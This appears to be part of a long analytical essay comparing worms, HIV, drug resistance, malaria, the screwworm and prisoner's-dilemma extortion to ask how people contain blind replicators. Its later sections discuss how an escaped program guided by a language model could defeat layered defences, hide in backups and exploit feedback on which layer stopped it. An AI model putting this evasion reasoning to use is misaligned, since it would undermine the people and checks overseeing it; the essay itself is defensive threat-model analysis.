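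A worm could spread even faster than Slammer did. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes the abstract of a 2004 paper by several of the same researchers, who simulated a version of Slammer that starts with a list of all the vulnerable machines. In the simulation, it infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Such a worm needs no awareness, but its speed depends on a person having the foresight to compile the list beforehand.

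### The epidemic version

Diseases spread more slowly, but people also take longer to respond to them. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when health workers can stop a new disease without a drug or a vaccine. The simplest way is to isolate people as soon as they fall ill.

Their answer depends on two numbers. The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is how many people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody is taking precautions. The other number, $\theta$, is the share of those infections that happen before the person has symptoms, or that come from people who never have any. If health workers isolate a share $\varepsilon$ of the sick immediately, each case infects on average

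$$R_I = R_0(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\theta)$$

other people. The outbreak dies out if this is below one. When isolation is perfect, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the condition becomes $R_0\theta<1$. In other words, the average patient has to infect fewer than one person before feeling ill. It is the same condition as for blacklisting, with symptoms taking the place of detection by the network.

For example, suppose each case infects four people on average, 10% of them before symptoms appear. If everyone is isolated as soon as symptoms appear, each case infects 0.4 people. If isolation catches only 90% of the sick, the other 10% raise the average by 0.36 to 0.76, which is still below one, so the outbreak shrinks.

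The table multiplies the paper's estimates for four viruses. The last column gives the conclusion that Fraser and colleagues reached.

| Disease | $R_0$ | $\theta$ | $R_0\theta$ | Can simple measures control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | Under 0.44 | Yes, by isolating the sick |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Under 20% | Under 2 | Yes, if people also trace and quarantine contacts |
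| Pandemic influenza | Under 21 | 30% to 50% | Up to about 10 | Very difficult, even with both measures |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Over 80% | About 0.8 to 5 | Both would have done little early on |

Some of these estimates are rough. The limit of 21 for influenza comes from a 1978 outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where pupils lived close together, and would be much lower in ordinary towns. With an $R_0$ of 2, the product for influenza is between 0.6 and 1, so perfect isolation would barely work. But real isolation is never perfect, and the model assumes that contact tracing is 100% effective.

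The condition depends on how much a process spreads before the countermeasure acts, not on speed itself, so a slow process that nobody notices can do as well as a fast one. Slammer got ahead of the response by spreading quickly. HIV spreads far more slowly than influenza, but by this measure it is at least as hard to control, because people pass it on for years before they feel ill, so the response comes very late.

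Speed matters again when isolation takes time. Fraser and colleagues count every infection that happens before isolation as part of $\theta$, so any delay makes $\theta$ larger, by an amount that depends on the disease. In SARS patients the amount of virus peaks five to ten days after symptoms begin, so a hospital that admits somebody two days after symptoms begin has still acted before the most infectious period. Hong Kong contained its 2003 outbreak even though delays of two days or more persisted throughout. Influenza patients are infectious for only three or four days, and a good part of that period has already passed when somebody who felt feverish in the morning leaves work in the evening.

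COVID-19 was closer to influenza in this respect. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate, based on 40 pairs of patients, that between a third and a half of transmission came from people who had no symptoms yet. If each case infected about three others, $R_0\theta$ was between 1 and 1.5, and even perfect isolation of the sick would not have stopped the spread. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that SARS may have been so much easier to control because its patients fell ill before they became infectious.

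The share of infections from people without symptoms can mislead during an outbreak because, as *Time from Symptom Onset* points out, it rises when health workers get better at isolating the sick. In the earlier example, $R_0$ is 4 and $\theta$ is 10%. With 90% isolation, each case causes 0.76 infections, and 0.4 of them (53%) happen before symptoms. An official who multiplied that 53% by the original $R_0$ would get about 2.1 and conclude that isolation could not work, even though it was working.

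### Defences prepared in advance

When people are too slow to respond, they can choose a response in advance and have a machine carry it out. The US stock market had a defence of this kind during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 share index. Regulators traced the crash partly to one large trader who sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. By then the E-mini had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

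A fall like this can cause further falls. Many investors leave standing instructions, known as stop-loss orders, to sell if the price drops below a certain level. One set of sales pushes the price down to the level that triggers the next set. The selling can spread like a worm, without anyone wanting a crash or understanding that one is happening.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* explains that the exchange designed the pause to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders by giving other traders time to send orders to match against them. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices stabilized.

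CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in thinking so, but regulators' slides for an SEC (2010) meeting also date the rebound from the pause. We can't tell from a single afternoon what prices would have done without it. The market also stayed fragile for a while, because far fewer orders were waiting to be filled than before, even after the gap between buying and selling prices had returned to normal.

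The pause met the delay condition because nobody had to notice the crash, find its cause or call a meeting. It worked by giving people who wanted to buy at those prices the few seconds they needed, not by removing any selling itself. A five-second pause in Slammer's spread would have achieved nothing, because nobody was waiting to repair 75,000 database servers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators praised the pause but warned that five seconds might be too short if a big news event was moving the market.

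Automatic defences are easiest to accept when a false alarm does little harm. A needless five-second pause barely affects traders. Blocking Slammer's traffic also did little harm, because the worm used a channel that few important services needed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* warns that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. An operator in that position would want to be sure before blocking the traffic, and that takes time. Automatic defences are hard to use for the same reason against a process that people depend on, like those in the previous section.

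Another kind of prepared defence works without an alarm. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal to limit how often any computer can contact machines that it has not contacted before. Ordinary users would hardly notice, but a worm has to contact new machines constantly. Limiting every computer could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten. In the race model, Code Red would then have needed more than three days instead of eight hours, which might have given administrators time to act. Slammer would have needed 23 minutes, which is too short for them to act. Both worms would still have grown exponentially, so the limit only helps if people act in the extra time.

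The best prepared defence against both worms was Microsoft's fix, which existed before either spread but failed because too few people had installed it. Many computers now install updates automatically, which removes the slowest step. But somebody still has to write and test each update, which *Internet Quarantine* estimated would normally take days. Attackers can also use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no update exists when the spread begins.

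### What speed buys

Speed can clearly help a worm cause an outbreak, but it is much less useful for surviving a sustained response, because of how people remove worms. Restarting a computer clears Code Red from its memory, but the computer can catch it again. At the peak of the first outbreak, the infected machines together probed each internet address about every 18 minutes, and Moore, Shannon and Brown report that many computers caught the worm while their owners were installing the fix. Slammer, at full speed, probed each address about every 78 seconds. Cleaning machines without fixing them is close to useless against worms this fast.

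Fixing the computers, by contrast, puts them permanently out of the worm's reach, however fast it copies itself. Each repair also slows the worm down, because a random guess becomes less likely to hit a vulnerable machine. So defenders can repair machines more slowly than the worm infects them and still stop it, if they keep going until few enough vulnerable ones are left. Slammer was not hard to deal with. A security expert interviewed by IT World Canada listed the options as restarting the server, patching it or closing the port. This advantage lasts only as long as the repair keeps working, and a replicator that changes can get round it.

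Slammer could have kept more machines if it had been quieter. *Inside the Slammer Worm* describes a version that stops sending traffic once it has infected everything it can. If it had gone silent after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to work out what had happened, and might never have found many of the infected machines. An attacker would find 75,000 hidden machines very valuable, but without an attacker the copies of the worm would do nothing. CodeRedII, which began spreading on 4 August 2001, used the same flaw as the original Code Red worm but was otherwise unrelated to it. It installed a back door on each computer it infected, which gave power only to somebody who used it.

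The remaining possibility is that an outbreak does so much damage in its first minutes or weeks that nobody can respond afterwards. Researchers who studied the Slammer worm thought its effects would have been far worse if it had carried a destructive payload or attacked more common software. Selection would not necessarily prevent this, just as it does not make HIV mild, because the damage can come after the spread. A worm that waited ten minutes before wiping each computer would already have finished spreading.

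Still, speed alone would not be destructive. Somebody would have to write destructive code, or the process would have to stumble on it. That code would also have to disable the people who could rebuild, nearly everywhere, and keep them disabled. Wiping every vulnerable database server in the world would be a disaster, but people who know how to reinstall them would remain.

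## Can people stop a blind process from adapting to their defences?

When a replicator can change, a fix against it holds longer if better variants spread slowly and if getting round the fix takes many changes.

### How long a better variant takes to spread

Suppose a population always has N members, and one of them has a new heritable trait that raises its average number of offspring by a small fraction s. If its lineage doesn't die out early, it takes over the population in roughly

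$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations, according to *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process* (2024). The 2 is there because the lineage takes about as long to grow from one member to half the population as it then takes to replace the rest.

With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the formula gives about 768 generations. That would take 16 days for a program that copies itself every 30 minutes, and 13 hours for one that copies itself every minute. Because the time grows with the logarithm of the population, a population of a billion would take only 1.8 times as long.

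The formula assumes a constant population size, but an escaped program's population is probably growing quickly or, if the defenders are winning, shrinking. The formula also leaves out the wait for a mutant whose lineage lasts. A useful trait vanishes if its first few carriers happen to leave no offspring, and with an advantage of 3%, a new lineage has only about a 3% chance of lasting. If the useful change occurs in one copy in ten million, a lineage that lasts will take about 3,400 generations on average to appear in a population of 100,000, more than four times as long as the takeover that follows.

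Another assumption is that no other improvement starts to spread during the takeover. *The Effect of Recombination on the Speed of Evolution* (2019) estimates that about Nμ ln(N) further improvements arise and survive in that time, where N is the number of copies and μ is the rate of useful changes. That is about 0.1 in this example, but would be 16 with ten million copies. Several improved lineages would then spread at once and slow each other down, unless they could swap parts and combine their improvements.

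The formula also slightly overestimates the time. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026) explains that the lineages that survive are disproportionately those that grew unusually fast at the start. *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* uses ln(Ns) instead of ln(N), which reduces the estimate from 768 generations to about 530.

For defenders, the most important assumption is that the advantage applies in every generation. If a variant is only 3% better at surviving a weekly scan, and no better otherwise, the 768 rounds take nearly 15 years. But a strong defence gives the variants that beat it a far larger advantage. In the earlier scanner example, evasive copies were the majority after three weeks. A strong defence therefore speeds up the takeover of any variant that can survive it, which is why some cancer doctors deliberately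 limit treatment. A strong defence also leaves fewer copies in which such a variant can arise.

### Demanding several changes at once

Defenders can stop a blind process from adapting through small improvements by making every partial solution useless to it. The best-studied example is the treatment of HIV.

*Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) reviews estimates that, in an untreated patient, HIV infects about 100 million cells a day and makes about three copying errors per 100,000 bases (the letters of its genes) each time. If N is the number of cells infected a day and μ is the error rate per base, the expected number of new viruses with k particular changes at once is about Nμ^k a day.

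| Changes needed at once | New viruses a day that have them all | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | Half a minute |
| 2 | 0.09 | 11 days |
| 3 | 0.000003 | About 1,000 years |

The error rate is probably too high to use here, since only some errors produce the particular change the virus needs. *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance* gives a rate of about one in 100,000, which would lengthen the last wait to 27,000 years.

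The first row shows why treatment with one drug failed. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that resistance evolved in nearly every patient within six months, and sometimes within weeks. In one patient who took only zidovudine, the virus fell below detectable levels and began to return after 16 weeks. Even a single dose can lead to resistance. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (Pennings, 2012) cites seven studies of women who took one dose of nevirapine during labour to protect their babies. Several weeks later, an average of 44% had detectable resistance to the drug.

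In 1995 doctors began to treat HIV with three drugs at once. Each drug alone is strong enough that an infected cell goes on to infect fewer than one other cell on average, and the mutations that defeat one drug don't defeat the others. A virus that resists one drug should still die out under the other two. *The clarifying role of time series data* reports that a patient's chance of developing resistance in a year of treatment fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s.

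The timing of the drugs also mattered. In a trial summarized by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), 78% of patients who started three drugs together had little virus in their blood after 100 weeks, compared with 30% to 45% of those who started with one or two drugs and added the rest later. When patients start in stages, the virus needs only one new change at each stage, as in the first row of the table, instead of three at once, as in the third row.

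### Why triple therapy sometimes fails

Resistance to triple therapy is more common than the thousand-year wait implies, and most resistant viruses resist only one or two of the drugs, not all three as the wait would lead us to expect. Pennings cites a British study of 4,306 patients who started treatment between 1996 and 2003. After two years, 13% had resistant virus, but only 1% had virus that resisted three classes of drug. In an international trial that Feder and colleagues describe, 79 of 327 patients developed resistance within two years. The virus resisted one drug in 35 of them, two drugs in 36 and all three in only eight.

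The calculation counts only new mutants, but some already exist when treatment starts. Pennings assumes that a resistant virus reproduces about 5% less well than an ordinary one when there is no drug. At the error rate above, each resistance mutation would then build up to about 0.06% of viruses. If the mutations are independent, 60,000 of the 100 million infected cells would have a particular mutation, 36 would have a particular pair, and 0.02 would have a particular three. A cell with all three would still be unlikely, but thousands of times more likely than the table suggests. In the model in *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection*, triple mutants usually exist before treatment under cautious assumptions, but usually don't under less cautious ones.

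Pennings estimates that mutants already present before treatment cause resistance in about 6% of patients who start triple therapy. Most patients with detectable resistant virus still respond well, probably because most virus particles never infect another cell. In the takeover formula, most useful mutations also die out by chance.

HIV can also combine two single mutants into a double mutant. Each particle carries two copies of the virus's genes, and the enzyme that copies them can jump from one to the other. If one copy has a mutation that resists the first drug and the other has a mutation that resists the second, the resulting virus may resist both. The same jumping can separate the two mutations.

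Probably more important, the three drugs are not always present together. They leave the body at different speeds, so after a missed dose the longest-lasting drug may be working alone. They also reach the brain and other tissues to different degrees. Wherever one drug works alone, a single mutation is enough for the virus to resist it, and the virus can pick up the next mutation later.

Feder and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients with missed doses and 1,500 with uneven drug reach, and neither problem, as modelled, was sufficient to explain the resistance seen in real patients. Missed doses produced resistance to one drug at a time and in the right order, but nearly all of it appeared in the first year, whereas real patients keep developing resistance after five years or more. Uneven reach produced resistance that kept appearing over the years, but only to one of the three drugs.

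But both predict, surprisingly, that the drug with the best reach or the longest life tends to fail first, because it is left acting without the others. In the international trial, all 35 patients whose virus resisted a single drug had resistance to lamivudine, which has relatively good reach and a relatively long life. The remedy is to improve the drugs it is combined with. When doctors in the same trial replaced one of these, nelfinavir, with a drug that lasted longer and reached further, resistance after two years fell from 24% to 6%.

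Pennings goes further, concluding that one mutation is often enough to escape and that three drugs work mainly by keeping the virus rare, so few mutants arise. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016) offer some support in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, where they found that under better drugs, resistance more often spreads from a single lineage, as it would if resistant mutants had become scarce. *The clarifying role of time series data* allows for another explanation of this pattern, so the question isn't settled. If Pennings is right, defenders who add layers but let the population recover between attacks are wasting much of their effort. When a patient stops treatment, the virus returns to its original level in about four weeks, along with many of the old mutants.

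The treatment works, whatever the explanation. WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024) reports that more than 90% of people on combinations that include the newer drug dolutegravir have the virus under control. The surveys it cites found resistance to dolutegravir at levels of 3.9% to 8.6%, and 19.6% in one group that had already been through many treatments. In programmes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supports, the rate of viral control is over 96%, according to CDC's *Monitoring HIV Drug Resistance Fact Sheet* (2026). But the drugs do not cure anyone, because dormant copies of the virus could persist in a patient for as long as 60 years.

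### Diseases that people ended, and diseases they did not

People have eradicated two viruses. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and in 2011 international agencies did the same for rinderpest, a cattle plague that had caused famines in Africa. Neither virus evolved a way round its vaccine.

Smallpox may have failed to escape its vaccine partly because it mutated slowly. But rinderpest stored its genes as RNA, as HIV does, and such viruses mutate quickly. A better explanation for both viruses is that a vaccinated animal's immune system attacks the virus in many places at once, so the virus would need many changes to escape. Vaccination also works before the virus has multiplied, so the immune system faces thousands of viruses instead of billions. Vaccines thus have both advantages of triple therapy without requiring daily doses.

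Antibiotics usually have neither advantage. Doctors often prescribe one at a time, for an infection that is already large. Feder and colleagues note that in many bacteria, unlike in HIV, a single mutation can give resistance to several classes of drug. Bacteria also acquire resistance genes from other bacteria. Many dangerous species live harmlessly on healthy people, where they are exposed to antibiotics the person takes for something else.

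The main estimates of the toll come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*. In 2021, resistant infections played a part in 4.71 million deaths, according to *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, which cites their figures. About 1.14 million of those people would have lived if the drugs had worked. *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance* gives the forecast for 2050 as more than 8.2 million deaths a year of the broader kind, about 74% more than in 2021. (*Synergistic potential* also repeats a much-quoted forecast of 10 million.)

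That is a terrible loss, but the rise is not out of control. It works out at about 2% a year, and the world's population will be larger and older by 2050. Since 1990, deaths linked to resistance have fallen by more than half among children under five and risen by 80% among people over 70. The fall among children suggests that people can save many lives by preventing infections, even while bacteria become more resistant.

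A defence can work in many places and still fail worldwide, as happened with malaria. In 1955 WHO began a campaign to eradicate the disease, mainly with the insecticide DDT and the drug chloroquine. Many countries got rid of it, but mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, parasites became resistant to chloroquine, money ran short, and WHO gave up its worldwide goal in 1969. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. Doctors now treat it with drug combinations, but some parasites in South-East Asia and East Africa have become partially resistant to the most important drug in them.

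Malaria parasites need several mutations in one gene to resist chloroquine, and this resistance seems to have arisen in only a handful of places. But one resistant lineage from Asia reached Africa and spread across the continent. An event that is very unlikely in any one patient can be likely among hundreds of millions, and it needs to happen only once if the resistant parasites can spread.

The same arithmetic applies to HIV. Roughly nine million people have the virus and are not on treatment, so new triple mutants should appear somewhere in the world about 24 times a day. These mutants have no advantage in a patient who takes no drugs, so they don't take over. To take over, a mutant has to arise where the defence is killing its competitors, but an effective defence also keeps the virus's numbers low there.

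### The return of the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, and people drove it out of North America by exploiting its ignorance. Female screwworms generally mate only once. US government scientists raised, sterilized and released enormous numbers of flies, so that most wild females mated with sterile males and laid eggs that never hatched. The United States declared itself free of the fly in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The campaign then moved south to Panama, where planes kept releasing sterile flies to stop wild ones from spreading north from South America. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) covers this history.

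In 2023 the fly got past the barrier. It reached southern Mexico in late 2024, and on 3 June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) confirmed a case in a Texas calf. By then Mexico and Central America had reported about 185,000 cases in animals and more than 2,000 in people.

For a while the defence in Texas seemed to be holding. There were 45 US screwworm cases by 10 August and 50 by 21 September. KEDT, a Texas public broadcaster, reported in *New World screwworm cases climb to 50* (2026) that the fly's northward spread had slowed and that USDA had released more than a billion sterile flies in the state since February. But by 29 November there were 191 cases, 104 of them from November, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). About half were still active.

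Nobody has officially explained the breach. USDA has pointed to a doubling of the cattle population near the barrier, farmers who didn't know how to treat wounds, and problems supplying the fly factory. Selection should favour wild females that avoid sterile males, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't list such avoidance among its explanations. Some researchers suspect the sterile flies themselves. The factory had bred the same strain for many generations, and flies that do well in a factory may be poor at winning mates in a forest. If they are right, blind selection contributed to the breach by changing the defenders' own flies.

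The defenders were also short of sterile flies. The Panama factory makes about 100 million a week, and USDA wants 500 million a week by next summer. Feedlot operators and meat processors, who have a commercial reason to relax the defences, pressed for the Mexican border to be reopened to cattle. USDA (2026) has been reopening it port by port, with another port due to open on 30 November.

The table compares the six cases.

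| | Where it survives out of reach | What gets past the main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Nowhere, since it infected only people | Many changes at once | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | Nowhere for long, since it died out in wild animals without cattle to reinfect them | Many changes at once | Eradicated |
| HIV | In dormant cells | One change, wherever a drug works alone | Controlled in most treated patients |
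| Malaria | In mosquitoes, and in people without symptoms | One or a few changes for each drug or insecticide | Gone from many countries, common in others |
| Bacteria | On healthy people, in animals and in soil | Often one change or one borrowed gene | Resistance still growing |
| Screwworm | In South America | Too few good sterile flies | Driven out, then back |

The refuge column separates the two eradicated diseases from the others most clearly. If the target has a refuge, people must keep the defence running forever, through budget cuts and changes of government, whereas without one they can eradicate it and stop. The screwworm, which has a refuge, got through after decades of success. But two eradications are very few to generalize from, and polio doesn't fit the pattern neatly. It has no animal refuge either, yet it has outlasted decades of vaccination. Most people who catch it never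 notice, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regains its ability to paralyse.

### What a software replicator would share

An escaped program would have refuges, so it looks more like HIV or the screwworm than like smallpox. It could sit in backups, on computers that are switched off, on unmaintained machines, and in countries that don't cooperate with a clean-up. Somebody who restored an old backup years later could restart the outbreak, much as a dormant cell can restart an HIV infection.

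Software defenders, however, have an advantage over doctors. A patch removes the flaw the program was using, so slightly altered copies of the old attack fail too. The program would have to find a different flaw, and a few small changes are unlikely to lead to one. The closest medical equivalent would be to redesign every patient's cells so that HIV could not enter them.

Layers of defence could also make software need several changes at once, provided that no single change defeats them all. A scanner, a firewall and an activity log may not meet this condition, because a program that obtains an administrator's password may be able to switch off all three. Similarly, a combination of three antibiotics may fail against bacteria that can pump out every one of them.

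If the layers are independent, random variation will almost never beat several at once. Suppose a program occupies a million computers, each making one copy an hour, and one copy in a million has a change that beats a given layer. Of the 24 million copies made each day, about 24 would beat that layer. A copy that beat two layers at once would appear about once in 114 years, and one that beat three would take over 100 million years. These rates are invented, and real ones could be far lower.

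### When the changes are no longer random

Layered defences would delay the program much less if a language model wrote its changes. Suppose the model gets any particular change right one time in a hundred, and the program can make 10,000 attempts a day. If getting past three layers takes three independent changes in the same attempt, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the program would get through after 100 days on average.

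The wait is far shorter if the program can find out which layer stopped it. It can then solve the layers one at a time, which takes about 100 attempts each, or 300 in all. At 10,000 attempts a day, that is 43 minutes. With k layers and a success rate of μ per layer, the number of attempts falls from about 1/μ^k to about k/μ. Defenders who allow this make the same mistake as the doctors who started HIV drugs one after another. The program doesn't need to understand anything to benefit, as long as it has a score that goes up whenever it gets past another layer.

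Defenders should try to hide which layer caught something, or at least delay revealing it. This is difficult because many defences are commercial products, and a program that obtained copies could test itself against them in private.

The formula 1/μ^k also holds only if the attempts at each layer are independent guesses. A model with information about all three defences could plan for them together, and it might solve all three about as often as it solved the hardest one. Combining the layers would then add little protection beyond that of the hardest layer alone, but a process that used such a model would no longer be blind.

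Keeping the replicator rare, as in Pennings's account of HIV, would still help against directed variation, because each attempt uses computing power. Running a capable language model takes far more computing power than copying a file, and most office computers could not run one. The program would have to take over better machines or use a model hosted by a company, which could cut it off. If defenders limited the program to 100 attempts a day, the wait for three simultaneous changes would grow from 100 days to 27 years, but a program that could test each layer separately would still need only three days.

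## How much does it help to model an opponent that cannot model you?

People who patch a software flaw or combine three drugs have first worked out how their opponent operates. Yellow fever gives some idea of how much that knowledge helps, because people in the Caribbean fought the disease both before and after they understood how it spread.

In January 1802 Napoleon sent 80 ships and about 31,000 men to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, according to *Yellow fever in the Haitian Revolution*. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, was ruling the colony almost independently of France. The historian Girard describes a careful plan for the fleet to appear at all the major ports at once and announce that it came in peace. The planners had thought about Toussaint, but they knew nothing about the mosquito that carries yellow fever. It breeds in water stored around houses, so port towns were a terrible place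 to land newcomers. By the end of April the commander, Charles Leclerc, had lost a third of his force, according to Montana State University's account. He died of the fever in November, and what remained of the army surrendered a year later.

Besides the fever, people contributed a lot to the French defeat. The former slaves fought hard, and some of the early losses came from battle. Toussaint also planned around the disease, telling one of his generals to burn and destroy while they waited for the rainy season to rid them of the enemy. When war with Britain resumed in 1803, the British navy cut the French off. This is therefore a poor example of a blind process beating people by itself, but a better one of how little experience teaches without an explanation. In *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, Geggus (1979) repeats an estimate that 50,000 British soldiers and seamen died in the West Indies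 between 1793 and 1798, only a few years before Leclerc sailed.

The comparison is clearer in Havana, which the US army occupied after the war of 1898. Army doctors thought filth caused yellow fever and cleaned the city thoroughly, but yellow fever deaths rose from about 100 in 1899 to 310 in 1900. Late that year a commission under Walter Reed tested the Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay's 1881 proposal that mosquitoes spread the disease. Volunteers who slept for twenty nights in patients' soiled bedding stayed healthy, while those bitten by infected mosquitoes fell ill. From February 1901 the army screened patients' beds, fumigated the houses around them and poured oil on standing water. Havana had 18 deaths that year and its last case in September.

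Deaths in Havana had also fallen without any mosquito control, from more than 1,200 in 1896 to about 100 in 1899, mainly because the Spanish army left. Yellow fever mainly killed newcomers, since people who grew up in the city had usually survived it as children. A year with few deaths could therefore just mean that there were few newcomers. But immigrants kept arriving in 1901, and when the fever returned in 1905, the same methods ended it again. Doctors had no vaccine or drug, and they succeeded because the mosquito kept breeding in the same places after people had learned where it bred.

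### Extortion by arithmetic

A well-known result in game theory concerns an opponent that responds only by adjusting to what it experiences. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

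Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that when the game repeats indefinitely, one player can force an unequal split. Each player can always get at least 1 by defecting, so its surplus is what it earns above 1. An extortioner with a factor of 3 aims for three times the other player's surplus. To set its chance of cooperating in the next round, it starts from 1 if it just cooperated or 0 if it just defected. It then subtracts three times the other player's surplus in that round from its own, and adds 1/26 of the result, which may be negative.

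| Last round | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26, or 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26, or 50% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26, or 27% |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

In the long run the extortioner's rate of cooperation stabilizes, so the changes in the middle column average out to zero. Its average surplus is therefore three times the other player's, whatever the other player does.

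The other player still controls the total payoff. If it always defects, both average 1 a round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven, so the cooperator averages 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73. A player that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score will drift toward full cooperation, because cooperating more raises its score, even though the extortioner gains three times as much. Press and Dyson did not prove that it always gets there, but it did in every simulation they ran.

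They contrast this "evolutionary" player with one that has a theory of mind, meaning that it recognizes the extortioner could change strategy. Such a player can refuse to cooperate, accept a loss, and hope that the extortioner will settle for less. This works only if the extortioner is paying attention, and not if it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it.

This last point can also favor the player that cannot model its opponent. An extortioner needs to understand the game only to choose the four probabilities in the table, and blind selection could in principle find them. The opponent with a mind would then have to give in. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew they faced a machine, extortionate programs outscored generous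 ones, and more than half of them ended above the score for mutual cooperation. People punish each other partly to teach a lesson, which is pointless against something that cannot learn. If the extortioner does learn, refusing makes more sense, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending players can bring about fairness and cooperation.

### Extortioners do badly among themselves

Extortion works much less well within a single population. Two extortioners who meet both demand the larger share, so they end up defecting forever and earn 1 each. Someone who always cooperates earns 1.91 in a population of extortioners, and so leaves more offspring than they do. By the figures above, a mixture of extortioners and people who always cooperate would settle at about 44% extortioners.

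Tit-for-tat, a more discerning cooperator that copies the other player's last move, does better still. It always ends with the same score as its opponent, and the extortioner's rule allows equal scores only at 1 each. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 from one another, so a lone extortioner among them would earn far less than they do.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) matched a related coercive strategy, which holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2, against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Pavlov loses every match, averaging 2 against its opponent's 2.45 or so. But Pavlov players earn 3 from one another, while coercive players earn only 2 from one another. In their model, Pavlov drove the coercive players to extinction from every starting mixture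 they tried. Coercive players could survive if they recognized one another and cooperated, though Adami and Hintze expect that opponents would soon evolve to defeat the recognition.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 100 players that started with extortionate strategies and evolved through mutation and selection. The populations moved toward generous strategies, which reward cooperation, punish defection only mildly, and tend to score less than an opponent who defects. Extortion persisted only in very small populations.

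These replies concern players who must interact with their own kind. A replicator and the people fighting it are separate populations, and the evolutionary prospects of extortion "improve significantly" between separate populations, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). Its example is a host species that exploits the microbes living inside it. So evolution does not protect a blind opponent from people who have worked out how to exploit it, because those people do not have to extort one another. It also does not protect people from a blind extortioner whose copies rarely have to deal with each other.

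A more serious limitation is that both sides in the prisoner's dilemma can gain from cooperating, whereas people would gain nothing by going easier on a virus that kills its host.

### What a planner can get from a learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves more general results, which also cover games of pure conflict. In its setting, a planner repeatedly plays a game against a learner that chooses its actions by a fixed rule for learning from past payoffs.

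The learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned by playing the single best action every time. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero over the game. Many simple algorithms meet this fairly demanding standard. One, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each action and increases the weights of actions that do well. Natural selection similarly increases the shares of variants that reproduce more, so when selection is weak in each generation, an evolving population behaves roughly like such a learner.

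The Stackelberg value is the most the planner could earn by announcing a strategy in advance if the learner then chose its best reply. Deng and colleagues proved that against any no-regret learner, the planner can earn an average payoff as close to this value as it likes without announcing anything. It keeps playing a strategy close to the one it would have announced and waits for the learner to find the best reply. The theorem assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

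Often the planner can get no more than that. This limit holds in constant-sum games, where whatever one side gains the other loses, and in games where the learner has only two actions. It also holds if the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means it also has nothing to regret when it looks separately at the rounds in which it chose each action.

Otherwise the planner can sometimes do much better, by misleading the learner. This works on "mean-based" learners, which nearly always play whatever has the best total payoff so far. Multiplicative weights is one of them. In the game below, each cell gives the planner's payoff and then the learner's. (Deng and colleagues use a small positive number where the table has 0.01.)

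| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

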